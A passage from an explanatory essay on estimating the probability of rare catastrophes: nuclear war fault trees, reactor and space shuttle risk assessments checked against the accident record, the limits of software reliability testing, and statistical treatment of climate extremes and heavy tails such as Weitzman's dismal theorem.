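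In the later chapter, Hellman puts the risk of a major nuclear war from any cause at around 1% a year. He rules out 10% because deterrence had lasted 66 years, and 0.1% because a thousand years at the present rate would include about 15 major crises, at least one of which would probably end in nuclear war. The second argument again depends on the disputed chance that a crisis leads to war. If that chance is 10%, the probability of at least one war in 15 crises is 79%. At Bundy's 1%, it is 14%. Hellman (2022), in *CMC at 60*, puts the chance of full-scale war in a crisis like that of 1962 above 10%, but this is his judgement after long study of the crisis, not a calculation from data.

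### A fault tree for false alarms

False alarms are far more common than crises. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses them to estimate the chance that the United States or Russia launches missiles because it wrongly believes it is under attack. The paper sets out the failures that could lead to such a launch in a fault tree. If false alarms occur at random at a rate *x* and each has a probability *p* of passing the next check, alarms pass that check at a rate *xp*. Where there are several routes to a launch, their rates are added.

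In the American system, a signal from one sensor leads officers to hold a Missile Display Conference. If a second type of sensor supports the first, they hold a Threat Assessment Conference. If the attack still looks real, a Missile Attack Conference follows, and the president has to decide whether to launch. From 1977 to 1983, officers held between 43 and 255 Missile Display Conferences each year, and either zero or two Threat Assessment Conferences. Barrett and colleagues knew of no case in the United States that had reached the last stage. They knew of one rough equivalent in Russia, in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket looked as if it might be a submarine-launched missile and Russia's leaders decided not to launch.

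The model therefore has plenty of data on the early steps and almost none on the last. For steps that had never gone wrong, Barrett and his co-authors used Laplace's uniform prior. With the single case of 1995 as data, that prior gives an average launch probability of one in three, with a 90% range from 2.5% to 78%.

The same prior can cancel out the data on false alarms. Suppose there have been *n* alarms in *T* years and none has passed the next check. The alarms arrive at a rate of *n*/*T*, and the estimated chance of passing is 1/(*n* + 2). The product is close to 1/*T* when *n* is large, so fifty alarms and five thousand lead to nearly the same estimate. Barrett and colleagues noticed that when they assumed fewer false alarms, the estimated chance that each one would be taken seriously went up, which partly offset the reduction. Counting near misses improves an estimate only when there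 is separate evidence about how likely each one was to go further.

The preprint gives a median estimate of 0.9% a year and a mean of 2%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the median falls to 0.3% and the interval runs from 0.001% to 5%. As a check, Barrett and his co-authors calculated that 37 years without such a war rule out only yearly probabilities above 8%. They acknowledged that this is a weak test, because many readers would already consider 8% too high.

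They advised readers to give less weight to the specific values than to the ranges and trends. The model is more useful for comparing policies. In the model, if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year, because leaders would have longer to check an alarm. The model assumes that the chance of an alarm remaining unresolved falls exponentially with time. If one alarm in ten is still unresolved when time runs out, doubling the time leaves one in a hundred. An error in the probability that a leader launches would change the risk before and after the move by about the same factor, so it would largely cancel out of the comparison.

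### What the National Academies concluded

In 2008, Hellman and others petitioned scientists to carry out in-depth studies of the risk that deterrence fails. Congress later required the Department of Defense to commission a study of methods for analysing risk from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The first report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), did not estimate the probability of nuclear war. Its committee found little direct evidence on which to base an empirical estimate and noted that expert judgement is often all that analysts have. It concluded that the policy relevance of an overall risk analysis was "unclear", given the uncertainties and decision makers' differing attitudes to risk.

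The committee still thought risk analysis could help with narrower questions, such as how reliably a detector at a border crossing picks up radiation, which nuclear facilities need inspection most often, or how much one investment reduces a risk compared with another. Many of these questions have test data or require only a comparison.

A full estimate must also include every route to war. The committee listed seven classes of scenario, including pre-emptive strikes, escalation, accidents and unauthorized launches, and warned that the list was incomplete and that the classes could interact. The second report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), recommends breaking a scenario into a series of conditional probabilities where frequencies are lacking. It also requires a realistic and "in principle complete" description of how the harm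 could come about. Hellman's estimate covers one trigger, and the fault tree of Barrett and colleagues covers only mistaken launches, so neither meets that standard.

Scouras suggests in *Reflections* that historical cases, expert judgement, probabilistic risk assessment and complex systems theory should be combined, since none is sufficient alone. Combining them helps most when each method draws on separate evidence, and less when they all rely on opinions about how close the world came to war in 1962.

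Baum (2018) argues in *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War* that overall estimates are worth making despite the difficulty. Decisions about disarmament or launch alert reduce some risks and may increase others, so a government needs to know how large each risk is. Suppose lowering the alert level halves the risk of a mistaken launch but adds 0.1 percentage points a year to the risk of a deliberate attack. The change makes war less likely if the risk of a mistaken launch is 0.9% a year, but more likely if that risk is 0.02%. Both values lie within Barrett and colleagues' 90% interval.

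## How well have engineers' estimates of rare accidents held up?

The fault tree that Barrett and his co-authors used for false alarms comes from engineering. Engineers have used fault trees since the 1960s to estimate the chance of accidents that had not yet happened. Some of those accidents have since happened, at reactors and on the space shuttle, so the estimates can be compared with what occurred.

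### Trees of failures

Engineers call the method probabilistic risk assessment. They calculate an accident's probability by combining the probabilities of the failures that could lead to it. In 1981 Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick gave the field its standard definition of risk, a list of triplets

⟨*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*⟩,

where *sᵢ* is a scenario, *pᵢ* its likelihood and *xᵢ* its consequences. A NASA presentation, *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Shuttle Decision Making Process*, turns the triplet into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what happens if it does. The probability of a given harm is the sum over all the scenarios that produce it, so a scenario that nobody lists counts as zero. Kaplan and Garrick suggested adding a last entry for everything the analysts had not thought of, but someone still has to choose its probability.

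*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the two diagrams that analysts use. An event tree starts from an initial failure and branches forward according to whether each safeguard works. A fault tree starts from a failure, such as the loss of all backup power, and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Analysts add the probabilities of the causes when any one of them is enough, which is a very close approximation if the probabilities are small. They multiply the probabilities when all the causes have to occur and are independent.

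Imagine a reactor that loses its outside power supply once every ten years. It has two backup generators, and each fails to start 1 time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both generators fail in one power cut in a million, and the plant loses all power once in ten million years.

Now suppose that 5% of each generator's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flooded basement or the same maintenance mistake made twice. The chance that both fail is

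0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² = 0.000051,

or about 1 in 20,000. The answer is 51 times as high as before, although each generator is exactly as reliable as it was. Engineers call these common-cause failures. The table varies the share of failures that have a common cause, and assumes that such a cause disables every generator.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two generators both fail | Three generators all fail |
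|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 19,600 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |

A third generator makes the plant a thousand times safer if failures are independent, but makes almost no difference if 5% of failures have a common cause. That share is hard to measure because double failures are rare, so analysts look for circumstances that make a double failure likely. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* gives the example of two valves with a similar design and manufacturer, the same workload and the same surroundings.

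Even this version of the tree gives too low a probability, because it treats the power cut as independent of the generator failures. In March 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators.

### Reactors

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission decided to estimate the risk of a reactor accident. Even by the time the work was finished, American commercial reactors of the type studied had run for only about 200 reactor-years, and none had melted any fuel. By the rule of three, that record excludes only melting rates above 1.5% per reactor per year. Rather than rely on operating experience, the commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a calculation of the risk. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety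 Study* reports that one official, Hanauer, was persuaded but worried: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its report number, WASH-1400, involved sixty people over three years and cost about four million dollars. It put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, 300 times lower than any rate the operating record could have shown, and gave the uncertainty in its probabilities as a factor of five either way. Its executive summary included the claim, later notorious, that a hundred reactors were about as likely to cause an accident killing 1,000 people as a meteorite was to kill that many, roughly once in a million years.

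The commission then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bands were too narrow. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and an inadequate treatment of common causes. Some of the errors they found overstated the risk. For example, Rasmussen's team had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as the staff at Browns Ferry in Alabama did during a fire in 1975. Rasmussen's team had also concluded that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added almost nothing to the risk, which the reviewers found unconvincing. They considered it impossible in principle to cover every accident scenario, and thought an analyst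 could at most show, with reasonable assurance, that the omitted ones add little to the risk.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded that it no longer regarded the study's overall estimate as reliable, according to a statement quoted by the campaign group WISE International. Others thought the reviewers were too harsh. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argued that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, but agreed that the error bars were too narrow, by a factor of 13.

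Reactors have now run long enough to test the central figure. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) counted three core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and Fukushima. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. The table adds other ways of counting up to 2014.

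| What is counted | Core melts | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year | Multiple of the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Reactors that melted, worldwide | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 7 |
| Accidents worldwide up to Chernobyl | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |
| Accidents in the United States | 1 | about 4,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 5 |
| Accidents from a known type of risk | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 |

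Each row is open to objection. A single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Stopping the count at Chernobyl inflates the rate, because the period then ends just after an accident. Rasmussen's team studied American water-cooled reactors, which is a reason to leave out Chernobyl, a Soviet design that used graphite. But the American record alone has only one event, which gives a 95% interval from 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 700. Adding earlier accidents that melted part of the fuel in other designs, such as the one at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, would raise the rate.

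The last row favours the study most but is the least useful for prediction. Benjamin and his co-authors classify only Fukushima as a known risk. The study had left out the poor control-room instruments that misled the operators at Three Mile Island, and no risk analysis at the time covered the kind of actions the operators took at Chernobyl. Excluding such accidents shows that the study's team estimated the listed scenarios fairly well, but people who live near a reactor are also exposed to the unlisted ones.

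If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000, the expected number of accidents worldwide in 15,000 reactor-years would have been 0.75, and the chance of three or more would have been 4%. At 1 in 4,000, the upper end of the study's own range, the expected number is 3.75, which fits the record well. So the central estimate was probably several times too low for the world's reactors, and the stated range was only just wide enough. The record fits much less well with the claim that the estimate was 12 times too high. If that claim applied to core melts, the rate would be 1 in 240,000, and the chance of at least one in the United States by 2014 would have been only about 1 in 60.

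### The space shuttle

The shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from NASA's managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

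Feynman compared the figure with the record of other rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that great care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two such boosters, so its chance of a booster failure was about double these rates. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

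The shuttle's first 24 flights, all without a loss, could not have shown whether the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 or the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was closer to the truth. The chance of 24 flights without a loss is 79% at the engineers' figure and almost 100% at the managers', so that record was only 1.27 times as likely if the managers were right. The loss on the 25th flight was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'.

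But NASA had treated near misses on earlier flights as successes rather than warnings. Hot gas had eroded some of the O-rings, the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the boosters. On one flight the erosion had gone a third of the way to the depth at which a test ring failed, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

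On the night before Challenger's launch, with a forecast of 31°F (about −1°C), engineers and managers argued over whether cold made the O-rings more likely to fail. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C). Cherry's *Challenger* reproduces the graph they used and a corrected version. Their graph showed only the seven flights with damaged O-rings, which were scattered over warm and cold days, so they concluded there was no evidence of a temperature effect. They had left out the 16 flights without damage because those seemed to carry no information. With those flights included, the data show damage on all four launches below 65°F but on only three of the 19 warmer ones. If damage had struck seven of the 23 flights at random, the chance that it would include the four coldest would be 0.4%.

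Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley worked out in 1989 what a statistician could have told NASA that night. They used only the 23 earlier flights for which there were data, each with six of the critical joints. Their main model was a logistic regression, in which the probability *p* that a joint's primary O-ring is damaged depends on the temperature *t* through

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *a* + *bt*.

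They fitted *a* and *b* to the record and used them to estimate *p* at 31°F. They then allowed for the further steps to a disaster, in which gas gets past the damaged ring and the backup ring also fails. They estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, compared with at least 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. The risk at 31°F from joint failure alone was at least 13,000 times the managers' figure for all causes over a whole mission.

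The weak point is the extrapolation, since 31°F is 22 degrees colder than any launch in the data. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, repeated the analysis with six models instead of one. Five included a temperature effect, and their predictions were almost identical over the recorded temperatures but quite different at 31°F. Averaging over all six models widened the 90% interval for the chance of damage to a primary ring from 50–100% to 33–100%. The sixth model, which had no temperature effect, began with the same weight as the others and ended with 0.5% of the total. So the data left the size of the danger very uncertain but gave a clear reason to postpone the launch. Dalal and his colleagues had an advantage over the people who argued that night, because they already knew which part would fail and so which question to ask.

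NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two orbiters, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003. That is a loss rate of 1 in 68 flights, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights is 39% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, and about one in a million if it was the managers' 1 in 100,000.

Both figures may have been too low for the early flights. After 30 years of experience, NASA applied its latest risk model to past flights to estimate how dangerous each stage of the programme had been. The news site collectSPACE reported in 2011 that the estimated chance of disaster was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. Benjamin and colleagues cite a slightly lower 1 in 12 for the first flight. If the reported odds are right, the programme had a 7% chance of getting through its first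 24 flights without a loss. The people who built the model knew about both accidents, so these estimates are not an independent check.

Benjamin and his co-authors used the same model to estimate what a careful assessment could have found in advance. They reset its estimates for the two hazards that destroyed Challenger and Columbia to the low values they would have had if neither accident had occurred. Just before Challenger's last flight, with a true risk of 1 in 10, a thorough assessment would have given about 1 in 50. That is about five times too low, but still 2,000 times the managers' figure.

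### Why testing cannot prove software safe

The shuttle's computers ran more than 250,000 lines of code. Software is hard to analyze with a fault tree because it does not wear out. It fails in situations that its designers handled wrongly, and there are no failure statistics for undiscovered mistakes. The obvious alternative is to test the finished program.

The usual target for an airliner's flight controls is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed in 1993 that no feasible test can demonstrate that a system meets this target. By the rule of three, 95% confidence in a rate below 10⁻⁹ an hour requires three billion hours without a failure. That would take one computer 342,000 years, or a thousand computers 342 years. Testing a thousand computers for a year without a failure would give an upper limit of 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which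 is 340 times the target. If the test revealed a fault, the programmers would correct it, and strictly the count would start again with the new program.

Engineers can't safely estimate the failure rate of redundant software by multiplying the failure rates of its separate versions. If two teams write separate programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft crashes only when both fail in the same hour, multiplying gives a crash rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. As in the example of the two generators, that figure is right only if the failures are independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, partly because different programmers made mistakes on the same hard cases. Butler and Finelli pointed out that measuring how often two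 versions fail together, at the rates that matter here, would require the same impossible test.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year using Bayesian methods. If a program has run for a thousand hours without failing and we have no prior information about it, the continuous form of Laplace's rule gives it only an even chance of running for another thousand. The test therefore provides very little evidence about the next billion hours. Anyone who is confident of a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour after a test of practical length must have been nearly that confident before it began.

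Such prior confidence can be reasonable, since engineers also know how a program was written and whether anyone has proved parts of it correct. But it is hard to turn that knowledge into a prior without adding assumptions that nobody believes, as happened with the curve that Winkler and his co-authors fitted for the contrast agent. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Peter Bishop and others developed around 2011, avoids this problem. Assessors state only what they are prepared to defend, and the method uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the worst result.

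Suppose an assessor is willing to say only that a program has no dangerous faults at all with probability θ. The remaining 1 − θ could sit at any failure rate λ. After *T* hours without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next hour is

(1 − θ)λexp(−λ*T*) / [θ + (1 − θ)exp(−λ*T*)].

The test would almost certainly have exposed a fault with a large λ, and a fault with a tiny λ hardly matters. The worst case is a λ of about 1/*T*, where a faulty program still has a 37% chance of passing. When θ is close to 1, the bound on the chance of failure in the next hour is therefore about 0.37(1 − θ)/*T*. The table shows how much failure-free testing is needed to bring this bound down to one in a billion.

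| Confidence that the program has no dangerous faults | Failure-free hours needed | Years on one computer |
|---|---|---|
| No prior information (Laplace) | 1 billion | 114,000 |
| 90% | 39 million | 4,500 |
| 99% | 3.7 million | 420 |
| 99.9% | 370,000 | 42 |
| 99.99% | 37,000 | 4 |

With 99% confidence, 420 computers could feasibly finish the test in a year. But most of the assurance now comes from θ, which an assessor has to justify. A mathematical proof that the code meets its specification helps only if the specification is right, so justifying θ raises the same difficulty as estimating the chance of a flaw in the safety case for a particle accelerator. The result also depends on test conditions resembling real use. Conservative Bayesian inference is a partial answer because it prevents the assessor from drawing stronger conclusions than the prior supports, but it cannot supply the evidence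 for θ.

### Can the ranking be right when the total is wrong?

Many engineers defend risk assessment by arguing that its main use is to find weak points, which does not require an accurate estimate of the total risk. Lewis and his colleagues agreed. They called the method sound and recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission use it more widely to direct research and inspections, but avoid absolute probabilities where the data were inadequate. One of the group's seven members, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the risk of a core melt was far below the upper limit implied by experience.

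The best evidence for this defence came from the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Rasmussen's team had concluded that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed a large part of the risk, while regulators worried more about the sudden rupture of a large pipe. In September 1978, Lewis and his co-authors complained that the commission's priorities still did not reflect this finding. At Three Mile Island, a routine disturbance led to a small leak through a valve that had stuck open, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. Nobody had predicted that exact sequence, but it was the kind of accident Rasmussen's team had emphasised.

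A ranking of accident scenarios can be right even when the total risk is wrong, because some errors affect every scenario alike. If all the estimates are five times too low, their order does not change. Leaving out a hazard, however, can distort the ranking more than the total. A National Academies table for the shuttle shows a calculated risk of critical failure of 1 in 131 per flight, made up of 1 in 219 during ascent and 1 in 326 during re-entry. The calculation left out collisions with meteoroids and orbital debris. Adding these at 1 in 200 brings the total to 1 in 79, which is less than twice the calculated risk. The ranking was affected more, because the missing hazard was larger than either of the two listed. NASA appeared to have put much less effort into the risk of these collisions than into comparable risks.

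The shuttle's history also shows that a wrong ranking of risks can last a long time. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody was addressing its main causes. It fell in steps, mostly after the two accidents revealed those causes, and by the end of the programme it was almost ten times lower than at the start.

Benjamin and his co-authors propose correcting for omitted risks by adding a margin based on how far past assessments fell short. They compared the early failure rates of rocket families with the rates that engineers could have attributed to known risks. The two rates were about equal for the American Delta, which used proven parts from an earlier rocket. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, developed in a great hurry, the early failure rate was about ten times the rate attributable to known risks. For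 a new technology built under time pressure, with cost and schedule ranked at least as high as safety, they suggest adding about four times the calculated risk, which brings the total to about five times the original estimate.

A margin like this is probably better than none, and it fits the reactor record reasonably well. But most of the data behind it come from rockets, and engineers learned how much they had missed from rocket failures. In each rocket family, the chance of losing a vehicle halved after about 40 flights, because engineers found and fixed the cause of each failure before flying again.

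## How do climate scientists estimate extremes beyond the record?

Climate scientists have only one planet to observe, whereas rocket engineers can learn from repeated launches. But climate scientists have long temperature records and computer models built on known physics. A heatwave in western North America in June 2021 tested both.

### The heatwave that passed the limit

On 29 June 2021, the village of Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6 °C, a Canadian record. In *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022) studied the surrounding region, which includes Seattle, Portland and Vancouver. They averaged each day's maximum temperature over the region and kept the highest value of each year. In 2021 that value was 39.7 °C, compared with a previous record of 34.0 °C.

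They first fitted a generalized extreme value distribution to the years up to 2020, letting its location μ rise with global temperature. The estimated shape parameter ξ was about −0.4. A negative ξ gives the distribution an upper limit, μ − σ/ξ, above which temperatures have zero probability. This limit was 35.5 ± 1.3 °C. The distribution had fitted earlier summers very well, but the heatwave exceeded its limit by 4.2 °C. *Explaining the unexplainable* (2023) reports that another group's fit to weather station data failed in the same way.

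The table shows how strongly the results depend on ξ when μ is fixed at 31.2 °C and σ at 1.7 °C. These rounded values reproduce the fitted limit.

| Shape ξ | Upper limit | Yearly chance of reaching 39.7 °C |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 35.5 °C | none |
| −0.2 | 39.7 °C | none |
| −0.15 | 42.5 °C | 1 in 10,000 |
| −0.1 | 48.2 °C | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0 | none | 1 in 150 |

Philip and colleagues tried two other fits. When they rejected every curve whose upper limit lay below 39.7 °C, ξ rose to about −0.2, the curve matched earlier summers less well, and the return period was at least 10,000 years. When they added the 2021 value to the data, the return period fell to about 1,000 years, with a lower bound of 100 years. They used the 1,000-year figure but found none of the three fits fully satisfactory. In the fit that included 2021, the 95% interval for ξ ran from −0.5 to 0, which covers every value of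 ξ in the table.

Analysts usually leave out the event they are studying because they chose the place for its extreme weather, and counting the event would make such extremes seem more likely than they are. The heat covered about 1.5% of the world's land, so roughly 60 separate areas could have had a heatwave of that size. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year, one will happen somewhere about every 15 years on average. Philip and colleagues offer this as a very rough estimate, but it makes bad luck a plausible explanation.

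### Simulating summers that never happened

Climate scientists can use a model to simulate summers that could have happened, adding to those in the record. They run the same model many times with tiny differences in the starting conditions. Because weather is chaotic, the runs soon produce different storms and heatwaves, although they all follow the same physics. Scientists can then count the extremes in this set of runs, called an ensemble, instead of extrapolating to them from a curve fitted to observed summers.

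One ensemble in the heatwave study has 99 runs that together cover 4,090 simulated years. An event with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 has a 1.7% chance of being absent from the ensemble, compared with a 93% chance of being absent from 70 years of observations. An event with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 has only a 34% chance of appearing in the ensemble at least once.

A matching ensemble simulates 3,823 years without human influence on the climate. Philip and colleagues combined such comparisons from many models with the observations, and concluded that human-caused warming made the heatwave about 2 °C hotter and at least 150 times more likely. They found these conclusions less sensitive than the 1,000-year figure to the difficulty of fitting the tail. Their forecast for a world 2 °C warmer than in the late 19th century is much less precise. Their best estimate is that such heat becomes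 175 times as frequent as in 2021, or about once every six years, but their lower limit is three times as frequent, or once every 330 years.

Extra simulated years do not correct a model's mistakes, so if a model handles dry soil badly, all 4,090 years share the error. Philip and colleagues therefore first compared each model's seasonal cycle, its map of typical yearly maxima, and the σ and ξ of its extremes with observations. Of the three models available from the project that supplied the 4,090 years, only one passed. The check was weakest on the tail, because the observations were consistent with a wide range of ξ.

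A model can also reproduce ordinary summers and still miss a feedback that operates only in extreme heat. The 2021 heatwave would then resemble one of Sornette's dragon-kings, because it would have a cause that smaller heatwaves lack. *Explaining the unexplainable* points to air that condensation over the Pacific had heated several days earlier. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026), which studies the event with 1,000-member ensembles, notes that past heatwaves had similar ingredients, but that several of these ingredients were exceptionally strong in 2021. This fits a rare combination of familiar causes, though it does not rule out a feedback that amplified them.

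### The tail of climate sensitivity

Forecasts for the whole planet have a tail of their own. Climate sensitivity is the eventual global warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Without feedbacks it would be about 1.2 °C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and other feedbacks add to this. If each degree of warming causes a further *g* degrees, the total is

1.2 × (1 + *g* + *g*² + …) = 1.2/(1 − *g*).

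A *g* of 0.6 gives 3 °C, 0.7 gives 4 °C, 0.8 gives 6 °C and 0.9 gives 12 °C. Each equal step in *g* adds more warming than the last, so even symmetrical uncertainty about *g* gives the warming a long upper tail. Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker showed in 2007 that a bell curve for *g* produces a power-law tail, in which the chance of exceeding a very high sensitivity only halves when that sensitivity doubles.

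In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman tried to estimate this tail from 22 studies cited by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. He averaged their upper 5% levels to get a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 7 °C, and estimated roughly a 1% chance of more than 10 °C. He then added 0.067 to *g* for gases that warming would release from thawing soils, which raises 7 °C to 11.5 °C and 10 °C to 22.6 °C. He rounded the result to a 5% chance of more than 10 °C and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C, and called these figures "unbelievably crude".

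The economist William Nordhaus objected to Weitzman's averaging. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) describes two hypothetical studies of the same quantity, one with 10 measurements and the other with 10,000. If single measurements have a standard deviation of 1, the studies' upper 5% levels lie about 0.52 and 0.016 above the true value. Averaging these levels gives 0.27, but pooling all the measurements gives 0.016. Weitzman's method is right only if all the studies use the same data. Climate studies use overlapping but not identical data, so his distribution probably gave too much probability to extreme values. The IPCC's 2021 report gave a likely range for climate sensitivity of 2.5 to 4.0 °C, according to *Climate sensitivity* by the newsletter writer justdean.

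### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's main argument, which he called the dismal theorem, does not depend on those figures. It concerns how much people today should pay to protect people living about two centuries from now.

1. Let *c* be future consumption after climate damage, as a multiple of today's. An extra unit is worth more to people who have little. Economists often set its value at *c*^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, a unit is worth 100 times as much when *c* is 0.1 as when it is 1.
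2. The payment that a guaranteed future unit justifies today is proportional to the average of *c*^(−η) over all possible futures. Writing *y* for ln *c* turns this into the average of exp(−η*y*).
3. If *y* follows a bell curve with a known spread, the average is finite, because the curve thins out faster than exp(−η*y*) grows.
4. In practice, analysts have to estimate the spread from *n* observations and a prior. Averaging over all the spreads that remain possible produces a curve with a heavier tail, which falls only as a power of |*y*|. The exponent is *n* + *k*, where *k* comes from the prior.
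5. An exponential eventually outgrows any power. The average is therefore infinite, however many observations there are.

Suppose η is 2 and *n* + *k* is 11. As *y* falls from −2 to −4, consumption falls from 14% to 2% of today's, the probability density becomes about 2,000 times smaller, and an extra unit of consumption becomes 55 times as valuable. As *y* falls from −4 to −8, consumption falls to 0.03% of today's and the density shrinks by the same factor, but an extra unit becomes almost 3,000 times as valuable. The infinity comes from futures in which people have lost nearly everything, because there the value of an extra unit grows faster than the density shrinks.

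Weitzman removed it by setting a floor *D*, the level of consumption at which society dies. He derived the floor from λ, the rate at which people would trade consumption against the risk of that death. When η is 2, *D* is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption. Studies of what people pay to avoid their own deaths suggest a λ of about 100, which puts the floor at about 1%, while a λ of 1,000 puts it at about 0.1%. As λ grows, the justified payment grows without limit, and nobody knows the right λ for a whole civilisation. Weitzman told critics who would cut off the tail that the result would then depend on where they cut it.

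Nordhaus accepted the mathematics but thought that its conditions rarely hold. His simplified version applies the power law to consumption instead of its logarithm. The average is then finite unless aversion to risk (η) is high compared with the tail exponent. To estimate that exponent, he examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He calculated that an infinite average would require an η of at least 4, well above the usual estimates of around 2. But a power law in consumption has a much thinner tail than a power law in its logarithm, so part of the disagreement is about which to assume. The record of national slumps cannot settle this, because the most extreme observations all come from Liberia, and a country in ruins can still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid.

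Nordhaus also used ice cores to bound how much warming carbon dioxide could cause. Over 400,000 years, Antarctic temperatures rose and fell with carbon dioxide. Warming also releases carbon dioxide, so the slope of temperature against carbon dioxide overstates the gas's effect and can serve as an upper bound. Nordhaus put this bound at about 12 °C per doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman had anticipated this kind of reply, arguing that even if physics limits the temperature, nobody knows how much damage such a temperature would do.

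Nordhaus's objection to the value function is harder to answer. If the value of consumption falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth is 10⁻²⁰. People do not behave that way, and few would want their governments to.

Millner (2013) reviewed the criticisms in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*. Some economists had pointed out that an infinite value for the first unit saved does not mean society should save everything, since the value of further units drops once the future has a guaranteed minimum. Millner replied that no climate policy can guarantee such a minimum. If policy can only make extreme warming less likely, the problem of infinite values may return. He considered a probability density for warming that falls as 1/*T*², as in Roe and Baker's model, and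 damages that grow as *T*². Expected welfare is then finite only if η is below 1.5. With the steeper damages that Weitzman preferred, η has to be below 1.15.

Millner agreed, however, that a different value function removes the infinity even with a heavy tail. That leaves the question of how bad a catastrophe is for society as a whole, which no one can answer from temperature data.

### Can past fluctuations date a collapse in the Atlantic?

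The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back at depth. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century if emissions follow their current course. Press coverage quoted in beSpacific's *Gulf stream could collapse as early as 2025* gives a range of 2025 to 2095.

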